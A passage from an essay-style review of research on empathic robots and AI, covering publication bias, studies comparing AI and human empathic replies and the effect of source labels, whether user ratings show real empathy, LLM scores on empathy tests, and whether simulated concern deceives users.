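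If journals then publish the 25 successes and the other 75 teams don't publish their results, readers will conclude that the effect is huge. A new team that trusts this literature will calculate that 17 people per group are enough, which will give it only about a 28% chance of success. Teams may also measure many outcomes and report only the ones that worked. *Crisis Ahead?* warns that researchers could make almost any new robot feature look like an improvement this way.

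The small original experiment on politeness to computers may have overstated the effect. Its t-value implies an effect size (d) of about 1.6, whereas Heyselaar's much larger replication found −0.03. Chance and selective publication could explain the difference, although people may also have changed in thirty years.

Selective publication does not show that empathy has no effect, and disappointing results are sometimes published, as in the studies in Singapore and Japan. More participants would not solve every problem either. If a thousand pairs had played chess beside the iCat, we would know precisely how much people prefer a robot that sides with them, but not why.

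### Same words, wrong moment

Researchers could isolate the effect of fitting a robot's responses to a person's state by keeping what the robot says the same and changing only when it says it. Each participant could play chess against a computer while a robot watches, so that there is no human opponent to resent the robot's support. In the first version, the robot would follow how the player is doing and respond with encouraging remarks and matching expressions. In the second, it would replay the remarks and expressions it gave an earlier player, at the same points in the session. Both robots would be equally warm, loyal, talkative and lively, but only the first would be responding to the current player.

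Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment gives some reason to expect a small difference, since people responded well to compliments they knew were unrelated to their performance. An early iCat test also included random reactions, but it examined whether players could tell who was winning, not whether they liked the robot.

The main difficulty is that a shuffled robot may seem broken or cruel. If it says "Great!" just as the player loses her queen, she may feel mocked and dislike it, and the tracking robot would score higher only because the shuffled one was so bad. The researchers should choose remarks that are acceptable at almost any moment, such as "I'm still behind you", and add a third version that is polite but neutral. If players like the tracking and shuffled robots equally, and both more than the neutral one, warmth is probably enough. If they like only the tracking robot more than the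 neutral one, matching the remarks to the moment matters. If the tracking and neutral robots score equally and the shuffled one scores lower, players dislike badly timed sympathy but gain little from good timing.

Because the two main versions are so similar, the researchers should plan for a small difference. To detect a d of 0.3, they would need about 175 people in each of the three groups, or 525 in total. If everyone met both the tracking and the shuffled robot, and their two ratings correlated at 0.5, about 90 people would be enough for that comparison, but they would be much more likely to guess what the experiment was about.

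## Does it matter to people that the empathy comes from a machine?

Comparing one robot with another can't show how people would react if they thought the same sympathy came from a person. A chess player might enjoy the iCat's encouragement and still prefer the same encouragement from a person. Researchers have studied this question mainly with written replies from language models, which have no face, voice or body, so some of the results may not apply to physical robots.

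### When readers don't know who wrote the reply

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, British Medical Bulletin, 2025) reviews 15 studies that compared chatbots' replies to patients with replies from doctors, nurses and other staff. In 13 of them, a chatbot was rated significantly more empathic than the professionals. The other two, both in dermatology, favoured the professionals.

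The reviewers could pool 13 of the studies, which gave an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations in favour of chatbots (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a difference of that size, a chatbot's reply would seem more empathic than a professional's in about 73% of random pairings. But individual results ranged from −0.99 to 2.08, so the average does not reliably predict the result at any one clinic. Two of the studies that favoured chatbots also had confidence intervals that included zero in the pooled analysis.

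The professionals' replies were not always a strong comparison. Six studies took questions or answers from public forums, where doctors reply to strangers for free and may spend little time on bedside manner. None of the raters was the patient who had asked the question, and only one study used a validated empathy questionnaire.

Length may explain part of the chatbots' advantage. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher than the staff's, but its brief replies did not. The advantage may therefore not carry over to robots, because spoken replies usually have to be short. Pang and colleagues limited their Misty robot to fifteen words, whereas a chatbot can write a paragraph acknowledging somebody's worry before it answers the question. The review also contains no ratings of a voice or a face. Even in the one study where patients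 heard the replies, the raters read a transcript.

Other estimates of the advantage are smaller. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), readers rated replies from three language models above human ones, with an effect size (d) of about 0.4 for each model. The paper also cites a pooled estimate of 0.54 from 19 results.

The psychologist Mark Thornton, interviewed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, compares such replies to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight. The average is usually more accurate than most of the guesses because their errors cancel out. Similarly, a model trained on huge numbers of consoling messages can produce a good typical one, without the blunders a tired person might make.

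### The same words with a different label

Nearly all the raters in the medical review judged the replies without knowing who had written them, whereas patients would often know. Researchers can test whether knowing matters by giving everyone replies from a machine and telling some people that a person wrote theirs.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies, with 6,282 people, of how people rate empathic replies they believe come from a human or an AI. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed that theirs came from another participant. They rated it as more empathic than did those who believed an AI had written theirs, with a d of 0.34, which means that about 63% of them gave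 a higher rating than the average in the AI group. Across the nine studies, people also found the supposedly human replies more supportive. They rated these replies lower if they suspected that the person had used AI.

Zhao (2025) replicated this result in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project that repeated the first study with 272 people and a different language model and found an effect size of d = 0.47.

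Whether people believe a reply came from a human or a machine matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. According to a summary from Harvard, people rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same, whoever they thought had written them. When a reply shared the person's feelings or expressed a wish to help, they rated it higher if they thought a human had written it. Zhao found a similar pattern. This makes sense, because it is easier to believe that a program can work out that someone is disappointed than that it shares their disappointment.

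Most people who meet a social robot presumably think its sympathy comes from a machine. If they discount displays of feeling more than signs of understanding, they will discount an empathic robot more than a neutral one. Experiments that compare the two would then underestimate how much people would like the same behaviour from a person. This is only an inference from how people respond to text, and they might find a sad face harder to dismiss than a sad sentence.

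Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found weaker effects of the label. They asked 641 people to rate advice for a friend whose relationship might be ending. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half, and the labels did not always match the real author. The labels made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 500 people saw a clearer label on every page, and this time two of the four differences between the labels were significant:

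| Rating (1–5) | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Written by humans | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.91 | 3.60 | 3.46 | 4.05 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.41 | 3.08 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Cognitive empathy | no significant difference | no significant difference | 3.50 | 4.17 |
| Motivation to help | no significant difference | no significant difference | 3.93 | 4.28 |

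Festor and colleagues conclude that a text's wording matters more than readers' beliefs about who wrote it. That is fair for their texts, but their results conflict less with Rubin's than they suggest. They counted only p-values below .01 as significant. In the first experiment, the AI label produced the lowest average on all four ratings, for both human and AI texts, and two of the p-values were .038 and .059. The labels were also easy to miss, since the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 participants for not correctly recalling their instructions.

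The participants' role may explain the rest of the difference. Rubin's participants received a reply about their own lives, while Festor's judged advice to somebody else. An onlooker can admire a kind message without needing its author to care. Similarly, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that onlookers preferred AI replies even when they knew which replies were written by AI. Researchers who show people videos of a robot comforting someone else may therefore miss much of the effect of its being a machine.

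*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, describes two opposing effects: people prefer a machine's words to a person's, but they think less of the words when they know a machine produced them. If the first effect is larger, people will still rate a machine's reply above a person's when they know the source of both.

### Choosing a person anyway

People may rate a machine's empathy higher and still choose a human's. In the first of four studies by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, 152 people imagined 20 distressing events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had just died in his sleep. After each event, they chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI" and read a reply that actually came from the source they chose. Student research assistants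 wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the others.

The second study repeated this with university students. The third used human replies selected for their quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders. In the fourth, people described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for the reply to each, and later read a reply to one or two of them.

| Study | Participants | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (1–7) | AI's lead in perceived effort (1–5) |
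|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined events | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2. Imagined events | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3. Selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4. People's own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The ratings are for empathy, except in the first study, where they combine six questions about the reply. All the differences are significant. People choose humans more often but rate the AI's replies higher, a pattern Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox".

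The preference for humans was consistent but mild. In the first study, participants chose the human deck an average of between 11 and 12 times out of 20, and a quarter of them chose the AI most of the time. Some people may have tried both decks out of curiosity, which would hide a stronger preference. They also gave up nothing by choosing a human. Rubin and colleagues provide better evidence of a strong preference, because their participants were willing to wait a substantial time for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply immediately.

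The difference in ratings also calls for some caution, because people rated only the replies they had chosen. In the fourth study, someone might have chosen a human for a painful family quarrel and the AI for a promotion at work. A promotion is easier to respond to well, so the AI could have scored higher without being better at empathy. Random assignment would have avoided this problem, but it would also have removed the choice.

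The pattern is a paradox only if people choose empathy for its quality alone. Most of us would rather have a clumsy letter from a friend than a well-worded printed card, but the humans in these studies were strangers. In the first three studies, they had written their replies in advance for nobody in particular. In the fourth, a person read each participant's story and answered it, yet participants chose humans about as often as before. Perhaps they wanted a human reply, whoever it came from, or were avoiding AI. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that the preference may reflect a broader aversion to algorithms.

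In all four studies, people saw more effort in the AI's replies than in the human ones. This result is more surprising, since the psychologist Anat Perry has argued that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, and we might therefore expect the opposite. People may have answered as if the AI were a person, or mistaken length and detail for effort.

People rated replies as more empathic when they seemed to take more effort, especially if a human had written them. In the second study, each extra point for effort was associated with about 1.0 extra points for empathy in human replies and 0.6 in AI replies. This doesn't show that apparent effort caused the higher empathy ratings, since a reader who likes a reply will probably rate it highly on everything. If apparent effort does matter, a robot could seem more empathic by turning towards the speaker and taking time to answer,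 and less empathic by repeating the same encouraging line every week.

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says people who use AI more often were no more willing to choose its empathy. Wenger suggests AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. This matters for care robots because a resident who wakes up frightened at night may have to choose between a robot and nobody. The four studies always offered a human option and compared text with text. Wenger and colleagues say a voice or a physical presence might change the results.

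### Do people behave differently towards a machine?

The idea that computers are social actors suggests that people will behave much the same towards a program as towards a person. Shechtman and Horowitz tested this in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003) with 130 students, who discussed by text which items would help them survive in a desert. Some thought their partner was a computer program, and others thought it was a student in the next room, but everyone received scripted replies from the same program.

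Students who thought they were talking to a person wrote more per comment than those who thought they were talking to a machine (35 words against 28) and spent longer on each one (89 seconds against 72). They also made over four times as many remarks that dealt with the relationship, such as compliments, personal details, advice and sarcasm (11.9 against 2.8 on average). Two readers who didn't know what each student believed guessed it correctly from the transcript 79% of the time.

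Some students were also more hostile when they thought their partner was a person. Half of the partners gave orders, such as "Put it higher." Assertive students made nearly three hostile remarks on average when they thought a bossy partner was a person, but fewer than one when they thought it was a program. People may be calmer with a machine because they care less about what it thinks of them, which could be useful for a robot that has to remind patients to take their medicine.

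Students made some social remarks even to the supposed program, so Reeves and Nass may still be right that people apply social rules to computers, even if less strongly than to each other. But these results fit badly with the stronger claim that people treat computers and humans alike. The students also rated both partners as equally expert, so a questionnaire about competence alone would have missed the difference in how the students treated them.

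The experiment probably exaggerates the difference for today's machines. The students had just sat in the same room as their supposed human partner and might have expected to see them again. In 2003, a student who thought she was typing to a program also had little reason to expect it to understand a joke. People would presumably make more social remarks to a talking robot with a face, but how many more is unknown.

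### When the machine is in the room

There is very little evidence on whether it matters who people think is controlling a physical robot. *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, describes one of the few relevant experiments. Thirty-three people met a Pepper robot in a house, where it asked for their identification, got them to feed a cat, and invited them to play Sudoku and dance. The researchers told 16 people that the robot was autonomous and 17 that a human was controlling it, but a human operator triggered its behaviour in both cases.

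People who thought the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36 against 5.16, p = .038). They also rated it as warmer, but not significantly (5.01 against 4.30, p = .15), and both groups were about equally willing to do what it asked. The sincerity result is the opposite of the results for text, where people thought better of a supposed human. But it was one of four comparisons on the trust questionnaire and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

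The groups' experiences also differed in more than whether they believed a person controlled the robot. Those who believed this had seen the control room, and someone came in before each task to adjust the robot and announce that it was ready. These interruptions alone could have made the robot seem less sincere. A robot that says "I" may also seem like a puppet when people know that someone else is choosing its words. And since Pepper had nobody to comfort, the experiment doesn't show whether people would value its sympathy more if they thought a person was behind it.

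Labels may have less influence once people meet the robot in person. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, showed 77 people online a picture of a NAO robot with one of two descriptions. People attributed more of a mind to the robot when the description suggested it had one (d = 0.76). When the researchers varied both the description and the robot's behaviour in a real game with the robot, neither had the effect they had found online. The descriptions did not concern who controlled the robot, but the result suggests that a label that influences people online may not do so in person.

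A direct test would use an empathic robot with fixed lines and tell only some people that a person was speaking through it. The researchers would also have to check what everyone believed, since people can be unsure who is controlling the robot, as they were with Misty. Some people who rated robots in earlier experiments may also have suspected a hidden human and given that human some of the credit.

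## Do good ratings show that a robot has empathy?

Suppose that a large, well-controlled experiment found that people rate a robot as highly empathic, and that its responses to their feelings explained the ratings. It would be tempting to conclude that the robot has empathy. We can set out the reasoning in four steps:

1. People rate the robot as empathic.
2. People who rate a robot as empathic believe that it has empathy.
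3. If people believe that a robot has empathy, it probably does.
4. So the robot probably has empathy.

The iCat that watched two people play chess is a good test case because we know it read only the chessboard. The players it favoured still rated it higher than their opponents did on knowing when they were upset. Step 1 is doubtful here, since even the favoured players' average was just below the midpoint of the scale. But if every player had given the top score, the argument would still have two weak steps.

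### From a rating to a belief

Step 2 can fail because a rating may describe only what the robot did. A player who gives the iCat full marks for sympathy may just mean that it said the right things. People also respond socially to machines they don't think have minds.

In *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind* (2014), Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues sat 23 students in front of an android head that looked like Albert Einstein and told them it was a robot. Electrodes recorded small movements of the students' cheek and brow muscles while the android made happy and angry faces. Nobody had yet asked the students to copy the android, but they tended to smile when it smiled and frown when it looked angry. Of the 19 students with usable data, 18 moved their cheeks in time with its smile and 11 moved their brows in time with its angry face.

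A separate group of 203 students who saw the same android in person gave it an average of 1.05 out of 10 for mental states such as free will, consciousness and emotion. People who saw it only on video gave it about 3.6. But the students in the room found it more human-like than the video viewers did (5.7 against 4.3 out of 9), so a robot can seem more human yet less likely to have a mind. Because the students who rated the android were not the ones who mimicked it, we can't be sure that each student who smiled back thought it was mindless. But mimicry this common would be surprising if it depended on believing that the android had a mind.

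Researchers can instead ask people directly about a robot's mind, as Gena, Manini and colleagues did in *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023). A NAO robot helped 32 computing students in Turin with a crossword. With half of them, it pretended to malfunction after five minutes. It said it had a virus and was afraid of losing its memories, and it begged the student not to tell the programmer.

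On the older version of the AMS-Q, the frightened robot averaged 5.75 out of 10 for emotions and the ordinary one 2.87. This difference is significant (recalculated p is about .03). The recalculation assumes that the published standard deviations are really variances, because they are impossibly large for this scale. The other four parts of the questionnaire showed no significant difference. In a separate question, 12 of the 16 students who saw the malfunction said NAO seemed capable of feeling emotions, compared with 6 of the other 16. The paper reports p = .03 for this result, but an exact test gives about .07.

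Gena and colleagues suggest that students credited the robot with emotions because they felt empathy for it. A simpler explanation is that the robot had told them it was afraid. The other group also met NAO in a place with a weak internet connection, and its frequent delays in answering may have made it seem less alive.

Even if these students believed that NAO was frightened, they were not judging its empathy, because someone can be terrified of losing her own memory without caring about anyone else's.

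### From a belief to a fact

Step 3 is tempting because we rely on something like it with people. If all of a nurse's patients think that she feels for them, she probably does. The reasoning works because nurses who feel for their patients are more likely to give that impression:

odds after = odds before × P(high ratings if empathic) ÷ P(high ratings if not).

Suppose that 80% of empathic nurses get high ratings, compared with 20% of other nurses. If we began by thinking a nurse was as likely to be empathic as not, a high rating would raise the probability that the nurse is empathic from 50% to 80%.

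Designers can choose a robot's words and expressions for their effect on users. If robots without empathy would get high ratings just as often as robots with it, high ratings don't change the odds that a robot has empathy.

An experiment in Osaka shows how easily people can be wrong about what produces a robot's behaviour. In *Android Pretending to Have Similar Traits of Imagination as Humans* (Tatsukawa, Takahashi and colleagues, 2019), 87 people looked at ten inkblots with a lifelike android. For each picture, the person and the android both named an animal it looked like. The person first wrote their answer inside a box, where the experimenter could read it through a hidden camera. The experimenter then supplied the android's answer, which matched the person's for none, six or all ten of the pictures.

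People felt much closer to the android when it agreed with them. Average scores on the IOS scale were 2.1, 4.4 and 5.3 out of 7 for the three levels of agreement. The last two are well above the median of 2 for the Furhat robot that listened to people's worst memories, although the robots, people and tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

People also rated the android as more capable of feeling when it answered first (2.86 against 2.50 on a five-point scale, d ≈ 0.5). When it answered second and always agreed, 14 of the 15 participants thought it was just copying them. The amount of agreement had no significant effect on ratings of the android's ability to feel, although the paper's full title suggests that similar imagination made it seem more able to feel.

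The android had imagined nothing, but people whose android answered first and agreed with them had what looked like good evidence that it saw what they saw. The chess players who saw the iCat's expressions were in a similar position, because the robot would have made the same ones if two chess programs had been playing in an empty room.

### The opposite mistake

Even if a robot's script fully explains its high ratings, that doesn't show that the robot lacks empathy. If such ratings are equally likely whether or not the robot has empathy, they aren't evidence for or against it. Our friends' words and expressions also explain why we think they are empathic, and some of those words are rehearsed. A nurse who learned in training to say "That must be frightening" may still be moved when she says it.

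The iCat's program gives us good reason to deny that the robot had empathy, because nothing in the program represented a player's feelings as distinct from the state of the game. It is much harder to tell what goes on inside a language model with billions of learned parameters. We would also need to know what empathy requires in order to know what to look for.

### Feeling, motive and effort

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that a machine cannot have the kind of empathy that matters in medicine. Their example is a patient who says anxiously that her headache "just kept coming back". They cite studies in which patients gave hints like this and revealed more only when they sensed the doctor was responding to the emotion. A good doctor uses the patient's changes of feeling to try to imagine what the illness is like for that particular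 patient, which takes more than knowing how people usually feel.

They accept that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy, but they compare such a system to a psychopath who reads emotions well and doesn't care. Their argument doesn't depend on whether machines have conscious experiences, and they say that a person needs no particular inner sensation to empathise. In their view, the machine lacks attention motivated by a wish to help, so it can help only by accident.

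"By accident" seems too strong. A care robot that reliably notices when a resident is frightened and fetches a nurse does so because its designers built it to. Montemayor and colleagues could reply that the wish to help is then the designers', not the robot's. That is fair for today's care robots, but it doesn't show that no machine could ever have aims of its own. *Why care resists coding*, a more recent paper on medical AI, is more cautious. It links the lack of first-person experience to how current systems are built, and adds that these systems cannot answer for their care as a clinician can.

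Perry emphasises that human empathy takes effort and is a choice. The title of Perry's 2023 article states the conclusion: *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, gives the reasoning. People have limited time and emotional energy, so when someone gives you some of either, it shows that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up almost nothing by responding, and it would respond just as warmly to anybody else. Perry's conference abstract *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) adds that people value empathy partly because it predicts how someone will treat them in future.

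This is a good explanation of why people might prefer human empathy, but it doesn't show that empathy requires effort. A father may feel for his crying daughter without any effort. The argument may also apply less to robots than to chatbots. A robot can't sit with two residents at once, so its company is scarce, although who gets it will usually depend on a timetable.

### Adjustment, benefit and development

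Damiano, Dumouchel and Lehmann argued in 2015 that researchers should stop treating emotions as private events inside one individual and look at how partners adjust to each other. The philosopher Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I.*, describes related theories of human empathy, in which people understand each other by interacting and don't have to infer hidden states. These theories fit everyday experience, since we rarely try to work out whether a friend who is comforting us has the right inner state. They also focus on interaction, which researchers can observe.

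By this standard, the Einstein android did badly. People adjusted to its face, but it went through its expressions regardless of what people did. The iCat at the Portuguese school did better because it used visual cues from the child as well as the chess position. However, adjustment alone can't be enough for empathy. A skilled con artist adjusts to every change in the victim's mood, and the victim responds, but we wouldn't usually call this empathy.

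*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht et al., 2024) examines what people gain from expressions of empathy and declines to debate whether language models can be empathic. It argues that these expressions can leave people feeling understood and feeling that "someone is concerned for them". A lonely person who feels better has gained something, whether or not the machine has empathy. On this approach, users' ratings matter in their own right because they are reports of how users feel. But the approach doesn't support the claim that good ratings show empathy, because it doesn't claim that the machine has any. It also raises a new problem, since the comfort may depend partly on a false belief that someone is concerned.

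The roboticist Minoru Asada proposed in 2015 that robots might develop empathy in stages, roughly as children do. A robot would first copy movements and pick up others' emotions, then learn to distinguish itself from others, and later understand and care about what they feel. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the current and future practice of clinical cancer genomics* also mentions developmental robotics as a possible route to artificial empathy, starting with mimicry and emotional contagion.

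The advantage of this proposal is that it treats empathy as a matter of degree, so researchers could ask how far a robot has progressed. The difficulty is at the first stage, because a baby who catches another baby's distress feels distressed, whereas a robot that copies a sad face may only have moved some motors. Teaching the robot to distinguish itself from others would not obviously give it the missing feeling. Supporters would need to explain where the feeling comes from, or argue that the later stages do not require it.

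### Facts or words?

If people agreed on every fact about a robot, including what it detects, what it wants or feels (if anything) and how its users fare, but still disagreed about whether it had empathy, they would be disagreeing about what the word means.

Howcroft and colleagues point out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. People who say that AI can't be empathic because it can't feel are therefore applying a stricter standard. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) recommends that developers stop looking for "true" empathy and ask which capabilities a particular use requires. A robot receptionist may only need to recognise that a visitor is worried, while a companion for a grieving person may need much more.

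Other disagreements are about facts. Montemayor and colleagues think that no machine could have the motives empathy needs, while Asada hopes that machines could develop something like these motives. Montemayor and colleagues also doubt that patients who know they are talking to a machine would get the usual benefits of a doctor's empathy, such as coping better with bad news. Inzlicht and colleagues are more hopeful about what people can gain. A trial could test whether patients get these benefits, even if researchers still disagree about what empathy is.

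Calling a program empathic can also have practical effects. Montemayor and colleagues worry that if health systems do this, patients will expect less from human staff, and managers under financial pressure will pay for fewer of them.

### Giving empathy tests to language models

Researchers can also test the machine itself. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave psychological tests to eleven language models in 2024. Three of the tests measure cognitive empathy. The Strange Stories test asks for explanations of social situations such as white lies and double bluffs. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding asks which emotion a situation would produce. SEE-48, which they gave only to models that could process images, asks which of six emotions a picture of someone's eyes shows. The fourth test, the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, asks people about their own emotional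 responses to others. The table compares three of the stronger models with human scores from earlier studies:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories (maximum 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 (eight-year-olds) |
| Emotional understanding (share correct) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 (psychology students) |
| Emotions in the eyes (share correct) | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 (master's students) |
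| Toronto questionnaire | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | about 44.5 (psychology students) |

Williams and Rosman's claim that large models "consistently outperformed humans" on cognitive empathy is too strong, because two of the three models did worse than the students at reading eyes, and the human group that did best on Strange Stories was made up of eight-year-olds. These models are also well behind those of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

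A high score on the first two tests shows that a model has learned a lot about how people typically think and feel. This is part of cognitive empathy, but recognising that someone is joking because she is frightened is a different skill. A robot would have to do this from her voice and face, during a conversation, without a list of options to choose from.

The results for the Toronto questionnaire are hard to interpret. It has sixteen statements, scored from 0 to 4, and half are worded so that agreeing suggests a lack of empathy. Scorers reverse those eight, so a model that answered "never" to everything, as a machine without feelings might, would score 32 out of 64. All eleven models scored far below this, and five scored exactly 0. With reversed scoring, a model that answered every statement could score 0 only by giving the least empathetic answer each time. Some models may have refused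 to answer and been given 0, or the researchers may not have reversed the scores. The researchers don't explain in the main text how they treated refusals.

Better scoring would not solve the underlying problem. If a woman says that other people's distress upsets her, we assume she has noticed her own reactions, but a language model's answer may instead reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself. A model trained to deny having feelings would score low even if it had some, and one trained to be a loving companion would score high even if it had none. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is an imperfect measure even for humans. The questionnaire can't establish their conclusion that the models lack genuine emotional experience, though that conclusion may well be true.

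### Does unfelt concern deceive people?

When a robot without feelings says "I'm so sad to hear that", it displays sadness it doesn't have. This is deception only if somebody forms a false belief as a result and somebody else intended or at least expected that. An actor who weeps on stage, for example, deceives nobody.

Montemayor and colleagues call simulated empathy "manipulative and misleading" because it triggers responses that evolved for dealing with living beings who share our feelings. The experiment with the Einstein android partly supports this, since people mimicked its face even though they knew it was a robot. But people can respond automatically without believing that the robot has feelings. Schmetkamp compares our empathy for robots with our empathy for fictional characters, whose perspective we can take while knowing that somebody invented them. An adult can enjoy a robot's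 sympathy in the same way, without being deceived.

The comparison with Hamlet has limits because a companion robot, unlike a character in a play, speaks to its user directly, may remember what she said yesterday and may invite her to rely on it. She could easily begin by treating its concern as a pleasant fiction and gradually come to take it as real.

For people with dementia, the comfort may come from the false belief. Montemayor and colleagues accept that robotic pets can reduce loneliness, but think deceiving someone shows too little respect even when it helps. They would prefer supervised visits from real animals, or AI that helps people connect with one another. If patients know what they are talking to, the researchers allow something like a "smart journal" that gives feedback on emotions, provided nobody calls it empathy.

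In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, one participant wanted to protect vulnerable patients from being misled by simulated empathy, but weighed this against its benefits for patients with no family or staff available. Two others thought a machine might be easier to confide in because it would not judge them. This last benefit depends on knowing that the listener is a machine, so it doesn't require deception.

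Gena and colleagues note that children, especially young ones, attribute mental states to robots more readily than adults do. At the Portuguese school, all sixteen children gave the top score to the statement "iCat accepts me for who I am". Telling an eight-year-old that the robot has no feelings may not help much if the robot then looks sad when the child loses a game.

The pretence is much harder to see when a robot speaks by itself than when a parent makes a teddy bear talk. Defenders of such robots can reply that nobody accuses those parents of lying, but a child usually knows that her father is doing the voice, and she can take over the game whenever she likes.

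Perry's point about prediction suggests that false beliefs matter most when they lead children to expect things the robot won't do. A child may come to little harm from thinking that the iCat is sad about her lost queen, but expecting the robot to keep supporting her could do more harm, because the researchers will take it away when the study ends. Researchers could check for such expectations by asking children what they think the robot will do for them next month, as well as whether it has feelings.

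Designers can also write sympathetic lines that are true whether or not the robot feels anything, such as "That was a hard game, and you kept going." A robot that uses such lines would be more honest, but it might get lower ratings, because affective statements seemed more empathic than cognitive ones to the 111 viewers in the video experiment.
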